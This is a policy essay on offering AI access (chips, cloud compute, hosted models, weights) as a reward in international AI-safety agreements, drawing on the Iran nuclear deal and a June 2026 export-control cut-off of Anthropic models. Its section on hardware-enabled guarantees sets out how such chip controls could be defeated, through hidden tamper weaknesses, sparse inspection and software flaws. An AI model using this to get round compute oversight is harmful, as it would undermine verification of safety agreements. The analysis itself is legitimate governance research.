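Fixed terms for relief can help or harm the target, depending on whether relief continues or lapses when the sender does nothing. The JCPOA's short waivers harmed Iran because they had to be renewed every few months, which gave opponents repeated chances to end the deal. A sender could instead guarantee relief for a minimum period. That period should be shorter than the time the target would need to build a weapon after breaking the agreement. If building a weapon would take a year, a six-month guarantee would still leave the sender time to react, provided inspectors could detect the breach.

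Requiring an independent finding of a breach before a reward is withdrawn would reduce the risk that a state loses the reward despite complying. The interim agreement required the IAEA to confirm Iran's steps before certain payments, but nobody had to confirm a breach before the United States left the JCPOA. Under such a rule, the 2018 withdrawal would have had no basis. The rule would need some exceptions. For example, a state accused of cheating could keep inspectors out, so refusing them access should itself count as a breach. The IAEA also could not have ruled on missiles fired at tankers in 2026. A president could ignore the finding unless the rule was part of domestic law, though companies and allies would at least know who had broken the deal.

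Compensation for wrongful withdrawal has a loose precedent. In 2016 the United States paid Iran $1.7 billion to settle a claim over undelivered weapons. Iran had brought the claim to a tribunal in The Hague that the two countries set up in 1981. About $1.3 billion of the payment was interest, because Iran had waited more than 35 years. Iran had less success at the International Court of Justice, where it sued the United States in 2018 under a 1955 friendship treaty. That October the court ordered the United States to exempt humanitarian goods and aircraft safety from the renewed sanctions, and the United States announced the same day that it was leaving the treaty.

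A deposit would compensate the target faster than a court would. If the sender placed two years' worth of the reward with a third party, the target could draw on it if the reward was withdrawn without a finding that the target had broken the agreement. This would in effect give the target two years' notice. The third party would have to resist pressure from the sender, which Qatar did not do in 2023 when it held $6 billion of Iran's money.

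Longer notice would be the easiest improvement. Companies had up to 180 days to leave Iran in 2018 but only ten in 2026. OFAC made the short notice worse by ordering that payments to sanctioned sellers go only into blocked accounts. A sanctioned Iranian exporter that had legally shipped oil in late June and was still unpaid on 7 July could therefore lose both the oil and the use of the money. Exempting goods already delivered would barely reduce the sanctioning government's leverage over future sales.

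## What access to advanced AI could be offered as a reward?

Researchers have proposed bargains for artificial intelligence (AI) that resemble the nuclear ones. A state would accept safety rules, or limits on what it develops, and get chips, AI models or money in return. The governments and companies that control these resources already restrict who can have them, but mostly for reasons of trade, security and alliance.

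The most capable systems, known as frontier models, come from a handful of companies, mainly in the United States and China. Companies train these models by running an enormous number of calculations on thousands of specialised chips. The processing power this takes is called compute. Training produces the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, and anyone who has the weights and enough chips can run the model. Most customers never receive the weights, but send requests over the internet to computers that the developer owns or rents.

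### What is there to offer?

*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025) uses "benefit sharing" for efforts to widen international access to what AI produces. It describes sharing the resources for building AI, the use of finished systems, and the money those systems earn. The table divides these three categories further and adds safety know-how and access to markets.

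| Reward | Who controls it | Worth to a state without frontier developers | Can a sender keep others from it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced chips | A few manufacturers, and the governments that license exports | High, if it has engineers, electricity and data centres | Yes for new chips; less so once buyers resell or smuggle them |
| Rented computing power | Large cloud companies, mostly American | High, with no need to build a data centre | Yes; the provider can close an account |
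| Use of leading models | The developers | Useful at once, wherever people are online | Partly; users can disguise their location |
| Model weights | The developers | High, because it could run and adapt the model itself | Yes, until somebody publishes or steals them |
| Engineering help and training | Companies, universities and governments | High but slow | Partly; skilled people move and teach others |
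| Safety know-how | Developers and government testing institutes | Moderate, mainly for regulating foreign systems | Yes, but the sender usually gains by spreading it |
| Market access | Governments of large markets | High for exporters, low for others | Yes, if customs officers can tell which goods used AI |
| A share of income | AI companies and the governments that tax them | High, because it can buy anything | Yes |

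Chips are probably the easiest of these to control. *Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) points out that TSMC of Taiwan makes 90 per cent of advanced AI chips, and that ASML of the Netherlands is the only company that makes the lithography machines needed to produce them. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) notes that each item controlled by the Nuclear Suppliers Group has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, whereas many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three.

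Weights are harder to guard, because a thief needs to copy them only once. In September 2024, Belfield judged that no company's security was likely to stop criminal gangs or the company's own staff from stealing its weights.

The value of a reward depends on what the recipient already has. Chips are of little use without engineers, and Dennis and colleagues cite a report that only a fifth of the AI researchers trained in India stayed there in 2022. About a third of the world's people lack reliable internet access, and in sub-Saharan Africa only 37 per cent were online in 2023. Some governments might gain more from a power line or an undersea cable than from a better model. Price matters too, since a ChatGPT subscription cost $20 a month everywhere in January 2025. That is $240 a year, at least a fifth of average income in the countries the World Bank classes as low-income.

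A share of AI income would let recipients decide what they need. But AI companies' shareholders would have reason to object, and governments have rarely redistributed money from a single industry to other countries on a large scale.

Safety know-how is also a poor conditional reward, because a sender has good reason to share it even with a state that has promised nothing. Methods for testing whether a model could help somebody make a biological weapon, or for defending computer networks, can help prevent accidents and attacks that could harm other countries too. The United States shares satellite-tracking data with China for the same reason, to prevent collisions in space.

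### What do the proposals exchange?

Dennis and colleagues identify three motives for benefit sharing: economic growth in poorer countries; technological self-determination, meaning a country's ability to develop and regulate technology on its own terms; and the interests of the states that lead in AI, which might offer access to countries that join a safety agreement. Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024), in *Governing dual-use technologies*, also suggest using benefits to attract members, as the IAEA and the international chemical weapons inspectorate do. The IAEA is a weaker precedent than it appears, because countries do not have to give up nuclear weapons to receive its help.

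Conditions can work against the other two motives. A recipient that must use one company's cloud service, or may not develop competing models, gains economically but loses some independence. There is also a moral objection. *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology* (Gabriel and Kasirzadeh, 2026) argues that everyone has a claim to benefit materially from advanced technology. A government that agrees may see a conditional offer as an attempt to demand concessions for something it is already owed, much as Iran saw offers to release its frozen oil money.

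Five other proposals have more specific terms. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes certifying countries and restricting trade with those without certification. O'Keefe and Belfield each propose an agreement based on the supply of chips. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a treaty under which governments would pause the development of a dangerous model. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes halting progress towards AI substantially smarter than humans at every mental task.

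The table lists their terms. FLOP, or floating-point operations, are the individual calculations by which researchers measure training compute.

| Proposal | What members get | Condition | Who judges compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trager and colleagues | Trade with other members in AI products and possibly chips | National regulation that meets international minimum standards | A new International AI Organization, which certifies countries rather than companies |
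| O'Keefe | Access to chips and cloud computing; a choice of cheaper model access, technical help or cash | Regulating frontier AI and keeping high-risk systems from non-members | Experts from an international body, other members and, informally, the most powerful governments |
| Belfield | Permission to import the most advanced chips | A certified national system for regulating frontier AI | An International AI Agency |
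| Scholefield and colleagues | Possible incentives include joint research, shared AI resources and trade | Audits of models above a compute threshold, and a pause if the risk is unacceptable | A network of AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test models |
| Scher and colleagues | Security, and AI infrastructure for permitted uses | No training above 10²⁴ FLOP, approval and monitoring above 10²², and limits on research | A technical body under a council that the United States and China lead; both can also verify for themselves |

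The certification scheme would work mainly through trade. Members would ban imports of goods whose supply chains use AI from uncertified countries, and could also refuse to sell those countries chips. A stricter version would require a country to pass these bans into law before it could be certified. Governments would then have to act together to avoid punishing a rule-breaker, rather than to punish it as is usually the case, much as the Security Council had to vote to stop the UN sanctions on Iran from returning.

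By Baldwin's test, this is a threat to a country that already sells its goods freely, and a reward only to one that other governments have already cut off. Trager and colleagues also propose some clearer rewards. Their organization could monitor companies for developing countries that want the help, and it or a separate body would share safe AI technology. Some evidence also supports relying on trade. Scholefield and colleagues cite research by Steven Hoffman and others, who found that treaties have been more effective when they concern trade or finance and include ways to enforce them.

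O'Keefe's plan is closer to an ordinary exchange, in which the benefits compensate members for the cost of regulation. Recipients would help design the package of benefits and could choose the parts that suited them. He argues that the package would have to be generous because China may offer technology with fewer conditions, and because some people in developing countries feel that programmes like the IAEA's have delivered less than promised. A state that broke the rules could lose its membership and its access to frontier chips and software.

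He also acknowledges that AI chips are an imperfect match for highly enriched uranium (HEU), because they have far more harmless uses. Most countries manage well without HEU, but a country without AI chips could fall behind in medicine, science and much of its economy. Access to chips is therefore a more valuable reward, and refusing it is a harsher penalty.

Compliance would be harder to judge than in the nuclear cases. The IAEA could confirm that Iran had diluted a known quantity of uranium, but a safety institute would have to decide whether a model's risk was acceptable. The British institute has said that tests cannot currently certify a system as safe. If a reward depended on that decision, the two sides could easily disagree in good faith about whether the target had earned it.

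Scher and colleagues base their limits on things that inspectors can count. They would ban anyone from keeping a group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which were worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside monitored facilities. This would make a breach easier to define, but the limits are partly guesswork because nobody knows how much training makes a model dangerous. Scholefield and colleagues found that other proposals set thresholds for regulation ranging from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP, a ten-thousandfold difference.

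### What do governments and companies ask for now?

The United States controls chips through export rules. According to the Carnegie Endowment, a rule due to take effect on 15 May 2025 divided countries into three groups. A few close allies would face almost no restrictions. Countries under arms embargoes, including China and Russia, would be barred from receiving American AI chips. Most others would face restrictions between these extremes. The rule also covered where companies could store the weights of advanced models. By early May the Trump administration had signalled that it would replace the rule with a simpler one.

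A country's place in that system depended mainly on its relations with the United States, rather than on how safely it developed AI. The same was true of the terms CNAS (2025) recommended for the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia. It advised the American government to keep working with both on secure data centres, with safeguards to stop them from overtaking the United States in AI compute. It also advised giving other countries useful AI applications, partly to give them less reason to want frontier computing of their own. This resembles selling a country reactor fuel so that it does not build an enrichment plant.

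Alliance can be a strong motive for joining an AI partnership. *A Peace Etched in Silicon* (2026), an opinion article in the Jerusalem Strategic Tribune, reports that Israel and Qatar joined the same American-led framework within 48 hours of each other in January 2026, and credits AI with achieving what decades of diplomacy could not. This suggests that an AI partnership can attract governments with little else in common, but it is not evidence that either government changed its conduct to get in.

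Funding for these efforts has been modest. Dennis and colleagues report that the US export credit agency approved nearly $8 million between January 2020 and September 2023 to help other countries buy American AI. That is about a tenth of the estimated cost of the compute used to train OpenAI's GPT-4. In 2024 the United States also pledged $100 million through a partnership to build skills and widen access in developing countries. China has promised such countries AI infrastructure, products and services. Both governments can use these programmes to win diplomatic support and help their own companies find customers.

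Companies also decide which countries can use their models. In January 2025, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all excluded Belarus, China, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Syria from their main services, and Anthropic also excluded Libya. For these countries, access would be the same kind of reward as sanctions relief, and overcompliance could weaken it in the same way.

A licence to sell advanced chips to China would also count as a reward, as long as China expected the United States to refuse. If the United States granted licences for commercial reasons or in exchange for trade concessions, it could no longer offer those licences in return for restraint in AI.

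### Could states get the reward free?

Some developers publish their models' weights, so anyone can download and run them. Dennis and colleagues reported in early 2025 that the best of these open-weight models were fairly close in ability to the best closed models, and that India had made open-weight models a core part of its national AI programme. Scher and colleagues estimated later that year that if the United States alone stopped AI development, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months.

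A state that can wait for open models to catch up may get much of the reward without promising anything. Suppose, for illustration, that the best closed model would add $10 billion a year to a country's income, and that this figure doubles every year as models improve. An open model six months behind would add about $7 billion, so access to the closed one would be worth only about $3 billion. If open models were two years behind, they would add $2.5 billion, and access would be worth $7.5 billion.

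But serving an open model to a whole country takes a great many chips, so open models may make chips and cloud computing more valuable as rewards, even while they make access to closed models less valuable. In some fields, a few months' delay in getting the newest models could also matter a lot. For example, a bank cannot rely on last year's models to defend itself against attackers who have the newest ones.

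The supply of open models may not last either. Dennis and colleagues warn that it may depend on a competitive market, which rising training costs and some kinds of regulation could threaten. A safety agreement could also make open models slower to catch up with closed ones. Scher and colleagues propose banning the training of new models above 10²⁴ FLOP, about a quarter of the compute used to train DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open-weight model. Under that limit, developers could no longer train large open models to match the best closed ones, so access to those closed models would stay valuable for longer.

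### What could anyone offer the leading states?

The United States and China already have most of the things in the first table. Scher and colleagues would make the two countries founding members of the council that runs the proposed agreement, and they suggest offering access to AI infrastructure to attract other countries. The United States and China would each mainly gain an assurance that the other had stopped too, which is a matched concession that neither can deliver by supplying chips.

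China is a partial exception, because it wants advanced chips that the United States and its allies can withhold. But the same chips would help it train the models that an agreement would limit. One possible answer is to keep the chips in monitored facilities, where inspectors could check that they were running existing models and not training new ones. O'Keefe also mentions mechanisms built into chips to block risky uses, but treats them as more speculative. China is also trying to build its own chip industry, which would reduce the value of the offer.

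The United States depends on Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea for parts of its chip supply. In theory, those governments could make their supplies conditional on American restraint. But they rely on American military protection, so they are unlikely to try.

A leading state could instead promise the runner-up a share of the gains, which would make losing the race less damaging. If the runner-up believed the promise, it might do better by investing less and taking its share. But Dennis and colleagues point to models of AI competition in which sharing technology draws the weaker state into a race it might otherwise have avoided, because the technology brings it close enough to have a chance of winning. Sharing income may carry less of this risk than sharing chips, although a government can spend the income on chips.

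Frontier companies, unlike the states they are based in, badly need something that governments can withhold, namely advanced chips. Belfield suggests that governments let a company accumulate large numbers of these chips only if it submits to safety oversight. This would give the American and Chinese governments considerable leverage over their own developers, if they chose to use it.

Access is a more promising reward for countries other than the United States and China. O'Keefe worries that governments will loosen their rules to attract AI companies, and Scher and colleagues expect that if only the United States and China stopped developing more advanced AI, the next country would probably catch up within a couple of years. In January 2025, companies in France, Canada and the United Arab Emirates were already pursuing frontier models. The governments of these countries have more reason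 than the two leaders to accept conditions in return for chips, but their restraint would matter most after the two leaders had agreed to stop.

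## Would rewards of AI access be trusted, and could they be withdrawn?

In June 2026 the United States showed how quickly a government can cut off access to an AI model. On the afternoon of 12 June, the American developer Anthropic received an export-control order to stop all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) announced the same day that the company was disabling both models for every customer. Anthropic could not reliably check each user's nationality in real time, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 after US lifts export controls* (2026). The Commerce Department lifted the order on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. The department can withdraw access again, according to an Axios story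 republished by Ya Libnan as *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026).

Foreign governments had done nothing to cause the cut-off. American officials were reacting to a report that some of Fable 5's safeguards could be bypassed, a problem Anthropic considered minor. A state that had accepted Fable 5 as a reward for restraint would have lost it for nearly three weeks despite complying with the agreement. But no government had promised anyone this access, so the episode is better evidence of how fast access can end than of how a government would treat a reward it had formally promised.

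### How quickly could a sender take each reward back?

The table ranks AI rewards from easiest to hardest to withdraw. The withdrawal time for hosted models comes from the June order. The time for licensed chips comes from *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025), which describes chips that would stop working without regular updates. The other times are rough judgements.

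| Reward | How the sender withdraws it | Time needed | What the target keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted models | The developer closes the accounts | Hours | Work already done with the model |
| Rented computing abroad | The cloud company closes the account | Hours to days | Models and data it has copied home |
| Chips that need renewed licences | The sender lets the licence lapse | One to three months | Hardware that no longer runs |
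| Chips that need outside support | Suppliers stop repairs and software updates | Months to years | Working chips that slowly fail or fall behind |
| Chips delivered outright | It can only stop later deliveries | – | The chips |
| Model weights | It can only withhold newer versions | – | Every copy it has made |
| Know-how | It can only stop further training | – | People who can teach others |

The acceptance formula implies that a target should demand larger amounts of the rewards near the top, because they are easier to cancel. Withdrawing rented computing also costs the sender very little, because a cloud company can rent the same chips to another customer the next day, and might charge more when chips are scarce.

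A provider can withdraw a hosted model quickly, but it is hard to cut off only one country. The June order cut off American customers too, and reportedly even the National Security Agency, a US intelligence agency, lost Mythos, according to Financial Express' *US lifts curbs on Anthropic’s powerful AI models*. Future cut-offs may be more precise. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), a note by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, told developers to consider whether they need ways to check their users' nationality. In any case, a provider could easily close a single account held by a foreign government.

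### One promise of computing, delivered three ways

Suppose a state agrees not to train models above a certain size, and in return gets the use of 1,000 advanced chips for four years, or 48,000 chip-months. The sender could ship the chips, rent out the same capacity in its own data centres, or spend the 48,000 chip-months training a model and hand over the weights at the start. After exactly one year, the sender accuses the target of breaking the limit, the target denies it, and the sender withdraws what it can. The table shows the position a month later. In the second row, we assume that the chips need a licence every three months and that the target had just renewed it.

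| Form of delivery | Already used | Target can still use | Sender can withhold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rented capacity abroad | 12,000 | 0 | 36,000 |
| Chips at home, with licences | 13,000 | 2,000 | 33,000 |
| Chips at home, without licences | 13,000 | 35,000 | 0 |
| Weights | 48,000, all spent on training | The model, for as long as it has chips to run it | 0 |

If the accusation is false, the renting state has unfairly lost three-quarters of its reward. If it is true, the state with unlicensed chips can keep training the forbidden model on the chips the sender gave it as a reward. The state with the weights may have less need to train one, and can also modify the model it received.

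The target can still withdraw its own concession, but how strong that threat is depends on the form of the reward. A state with chips at home can threaten to start training, but one that rented everything may have no chips to train on, and so little to threaten with. Renting therefore gives the sender control over both the reward and the target's ability to withdraw its concession, which makes it the safest form for the sender and the least attractive for a suspicious target.

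### Chips that enforce the limits

The licensed chips in the example rely on a proposed technology called a hardware-enabled guarantee. In the design described in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), the maker seals each AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second chip, the guarantee processor. The second chip can sign statements about what the AI chip has done, so owners could prove they had stayed within a training limit without revealing their data. If anyone tries to open the enclosure, a tamper response wipes the secret signing key and can also permanently disable the AI chip by blowing microscopic fuses.

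The guarantee processor can enforce rules as well as report on them, for example by refusing to run a training job above an agreed size. Aarne and Petrie suggest that a group of major states approve each set of rules with cryptographic signatures, and that each update expire after perhaps three months, or one month at first. A chip would lock if its owner had not installed a new update or an extension by then.

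The most important question for a target is who can sign the licences that keep its chips running. If only the sender can, it can stop the chips for any reason. Aarne and Petrie describe an alternative in which a licence from any one of several major states would be enough, so the chips would stop only if all of them refused. That protects the target from one hostile government, but it also means one friendly government could keep the chips running after a real breach.

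The same hardware could also make a reward harder to take back. A sender could share a model that the target runs privately on its own chips. The sender could not retract the model, and the target could not copy the weights or remove the safeguards. This would suit a target that fears cancellation, although the sender would lose its leverage.

There are serious technical doubts about all of this:

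- Physical protection is a less established science than cryptography, and a designer could hide a weakness in it. People have long suspected the National Security Agency of weakening two encryption standards. Rival states could design the parts jointly, or nest one state's enclosure inside another's.
- Security takes time. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) compares options ranging from software changes to custom hardware, and describes a trade-off between security and speed of deployment.
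- Testing would miss small frauds. If inspectors took apart one chip in every 1,000, they would have a 63 per cent chance of catching a batch of 1,000 compromised chips, but only about a 10 per cent chance of catching a batch of 100. A single compromised device might be enough to steal a model.
- A chip cannot easily tell a dangerous computation from a harmless one, because the harm often depends on what somebody does with the result.
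- A software flaw could unlock a very large number of chips at once.

### Would two rivals join, and would they stay?

Aarne and Petrie use a simple model to ask when two leading powers would keep an agreement to limit AI. If both keep it, each gets a value of 1. If one breaks it, the other does too, and they race. The model has three quantities:

- w is the value of winning the race
- c is the chance that the race ends in a catastrophe for both
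- s is the chance that the side that broke the agreement first wins, if there is no catastrophe.

Losing the race and suffering a catastrophe are both worth 0. Breaking the agreement is therefore worth w(1 − c)s on average, and neither side gains by it as long as:

**w(1 − c)s < 1**

In their main example, winning is worth 1.5 and the chance of catastrophe is 10 per cent. The left side is then 1.35 × s, so the agreement holds if the first to break it has less than a 74 per cent chance of winning. The table applies the same formula to other values.

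| Value of winning (w) | Chance of catastrophe (c) | Agreement holds if the first to break it has a chance of winning below |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 5% | 70% |
| 1.5 | 10% | 74% |
| 2 | 10% | 56% |
| 2 | 33% | 75% |

The result depends heavily on w, which nobody can measure. Aarne and Petrie chose 1.5 as a compromise between two kinds of state. They put w close to 1 for states that care mainly about keeping what they have, and between 2 and 10 for states that value every extra resource equally. The 10 per cent is loosely based on a 2023 survey of 2,778 machine-learning researchers, whose median estimate of the chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction was at least 5 per cent. Governments might use a much lower figure.

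Joining an agreement is harder than staying in one, because one side may already be ahead. Aarne and Petrie write that a leader with an 80 per cent chance of winning might still join, given plausible values. At the values in their example, it would not. Winning is worth 1.5 and the chance of avoiding catastrophe is 0.9, so staying out is worth 1.5 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 1.08, slightly more than the 1 it would get from the agreement. It would join if it put the chance of catastrophe above about 17 per cent.

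It would also join if its rival offered something that raised the value of the agreement by more than 8 per cent. The rival could offer a lot, because racing is worth only 0.27 to it. In this case the reward would have to go from the weaker power to the stronger one, so chips would be no use. China might instead offer secure supplies of critical minerals, since the United States wants to break China's dominance in them, but China could cut those off again too.

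Assuming that losing is as bad as a catastrophe makes the agreement look more stable than it is. Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that most states would rather lose to a rival than be destroyed. If losing were worth 0.3, the 74 per cent limit would fall to 68 per cent.

The model also helps compare chips that only report what they have done with chips that enforce the rules. With reporting, each side can respond as soon as it sees the other cheating, which keeps the cheater's advantage small. Enforcement makes cheating harder, but a state that secretly got around it could build up a lead while its rival's chips were still locked. Aarne and Petrie think an agreement based on reporting would probably be more stable.

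### Where the nuclear comparison fails

Unlike reactor fuel, advanced chips need no further processing before a state can misuse them. The same chips that run a hospital's model can help train a forbidden one. Belfield proposes an agreement that would reward members with these chips, but also describes them as necessary for frontier training. This is rather like rewarding a state for not building a bomb by giving it centrifuges. Even if inspections stopped the chips from training new models, a state with more chips for running models could still make faster progress, because AI systems already help researchers find better training methods.

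Private ownership also creates problems that the nuclear bargains mostly avoided. Banks and manufacturers could make sanctions relief less useful to Iran, but a government decided whether to lift the sanctions. With a hosted model, the company owns the reward. Anthropic disagreed with the June order but obeyed it. Earlier in 2026, Financial Express reports, it had refused to let the American military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. A government may find it easier to stop a company from serving a foreign state than to make it serve one, so a state offered access would have to trust both the government and the company.

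American AI developers earn money from foreign customers, so they have reason to lobby against cutting off their access, whereas few American companies stood to lose when the United States left the Iran deal. Reiners (2026) argues in *Washington Could Defuse Europe's "Kill Switch" Fears* that a government wanting to coerce its allies has less self-destructive methods than ordering its most profitable companies to shut down their services.

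The value of AI access can also change within months, so a bargain that seemed fair may soon look unfair. Suppose a state receives 1,000 chips when its rival has 10,000, and the rival's stock doubles every year. After two years, the state's chips have fallen from 10 per cent of the rival's stock to 2.5 per cent, even though the sender has kept its promise. The state's concession can also lose value to the sender, because better training methods allow more capable models each year under a fixed limit on computing. The sender could promise a share of its best technology instead, or the parties could review the terms regularly. But regular reviews would give opponents repeated chances to end the deal, as the JCPOA's short waivers did.

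A paused AI developer could also restart much faster than a state could rebuild a dismantled enrichment plant. Finke (2026) notes in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* that the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months. If the chips are in place and only inspectors prevent training, restarting could be faster still.

Under the acceptance formula, this should mean that a pause requires smaller rewards than permanent disarmament. But the formula understates how much a country can lose from a short delay in a race. Finke puts the American lead over China at about seven months, so a four-month delay could erase most of it.

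### Is dependence a lever or a warning?

A state that runs its banks, laboratories and cyber-defences on foreign-hosted AI would lose a lot if the supplier cut off access, which the supplier can do within hours. The threat of withdrawal should therefore be at least as strong as the threat to Taiwan's reactor fuel in 1977.

Such dependence can be hard to escape, as Europe shows. The EU relies on suppliers from outside the bloc for more than 80 per cent of its key digital products, services and infrastructure, and companies still care more about performance than independence, according to Raconteur's *Despite Fable 5 warning, European firms resist AI sovereignty*. Paul Röttger of the Oxford Internet Institute, quoted in The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe*, said Europe would not be able to develop models like Fable 5 in competition with the United States.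 In *The Digital Sovereignty Trap*, Jacob Helberg, an American under secretary of state, likewise called the idea that every country should build its own AI "the surest way to stay a generation behind".

The EU's behaviour after the cut-off gives this view some support. Later in June it joined Pax Silica, an American-led alliance on AI supply chains. Reiners reports that the EU's senior digital official had asked for guaranteed access to American chips and models but got no guarantee, even an informal one. The EU did get informal guarantees in return that it would not have to copy American export controls on chips.

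The counterargument is that governments will pay to avoid being this vulnerable. Alexander Pröll, Austria's state secretary for digitalization, called technology that a country can use only with permission "a dependency", according to The Decoder's *EU seeks AI independence as Austria proposes luring Anthropic to Europe*. Britain's AI minister responded to the cut-off by pointing to a £1.1 billion investment in AI chips, am.ee's *USA käsib Anthropicul välismaalased parimatest AI mudelitest eemal hoida* (2026) reports. European companies can also download Chinese open-weight models, which Reiners describes as comparable to American ones and much cheaper to run. The Decoder objects that this replaces one dependency with another, but users would depend on China only for later versions, because a downloaded model keeps working even if its developer stops offering it.

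The American government acted on this reasoning in 2025, when it relaxed its controls on selling Nvidia chips to China on the grounds that tighter controls would lead customers to buy from the Chinese manufacturer Huawei instead.

It is too early to tell how much the June order changed. The European Commission had presented its plans for technological independence a week earlier, so the order added to an existing campaign, according to 24 Chasa's *Политико": Ограниченията на САЩ за Anthropic оголиха зависимостта на ЕС от AI*. Many of the responses to the order were statements made within days, and Europe still lacks the large data centres and electricity it would need. American leverage is therefore probably strong for the next few years, but using it for purposes unrelated to an agreement gives other governments more reason to reduce their dependence on American AI.

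A government could accept some dependence if it also had something to withhold. Dada, in *How Europe must respond to America's AI warning shot*, notes that Europe hosts 5 per cent of the world's AI computing power and the United States more than 75 per cent. She proposes attracting American data centres to Europe in return for firm access agreements. In a dispute, an American company could still lock its software, but the host government would control the site and its electricity.

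### When should the agreement end?

How long a reward must last depends on how long the restraint lasts. Finke considers an agreement between NATO's members and China to cap the computing power used to train a model, and asks when they should raise or remove the cap. Finke surveyed comparable treaties, including the NPT and agreements on biological weapons and the ozone layer, and found none that specifies conditions for ending the treaty completely. The treaties mostly set out how a single country may leave.

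Finke judges possible conditions for ending the limits mainly by how accurately they track the danger, how easily states can verify them and how much freedom they leave governments. A fixed end date is easy to verify, but it does not depend on whether AI has become safer, and companies could spend the last months preparing to race. If the limits ended after a period without AI accidents, someone who wanted them to continue could cause an accident. Progress in safety research would be the most accurate test, but experts do not agree on how much progress is enough.

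Finke therefore recommends postponing that decision. The agreement would last five years, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the limits. These conditions would have to cover AI systems that escape human control, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If the members could not agree on the conditions, they could extend the agreement for two years or end it.

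A member could also leave earlier on four months' notice if extraordinary events justified it. The main worry is that a country outside the agreement might catch up, and the fastest data centre took about four months to build. Only about 28 per cent of 86 international agreements in an earlier study had shorter notice periods. Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause if no outsider had a realistic chance of catching up.

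The paper's timetable suggests how much notice a member should get before losing a reward, though the paper does not design rewards itself. If a member has to wait four months before it can resume training, it should have at least four months' notice before losing the AI access it received in return. Otherwise the sender could withdraw access immediately while the member was still bound. Anthropic's customers had a few hours' notice in June. The sender could withdraw access sooner after a serious breach, provided someone else confirmed the breach.

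A five-year end date could also cause trouble before it arrived, as the expiry date of snapback did in 2025. A sender that expected an AI agreement to lapse might withdraw its reward in the final months, when continuing it would gain little further restraint. If the sender instead finished its deliveries before the restraint ended, it would risk the recipient abandoning the restraint early, unless the last deliveries were small.
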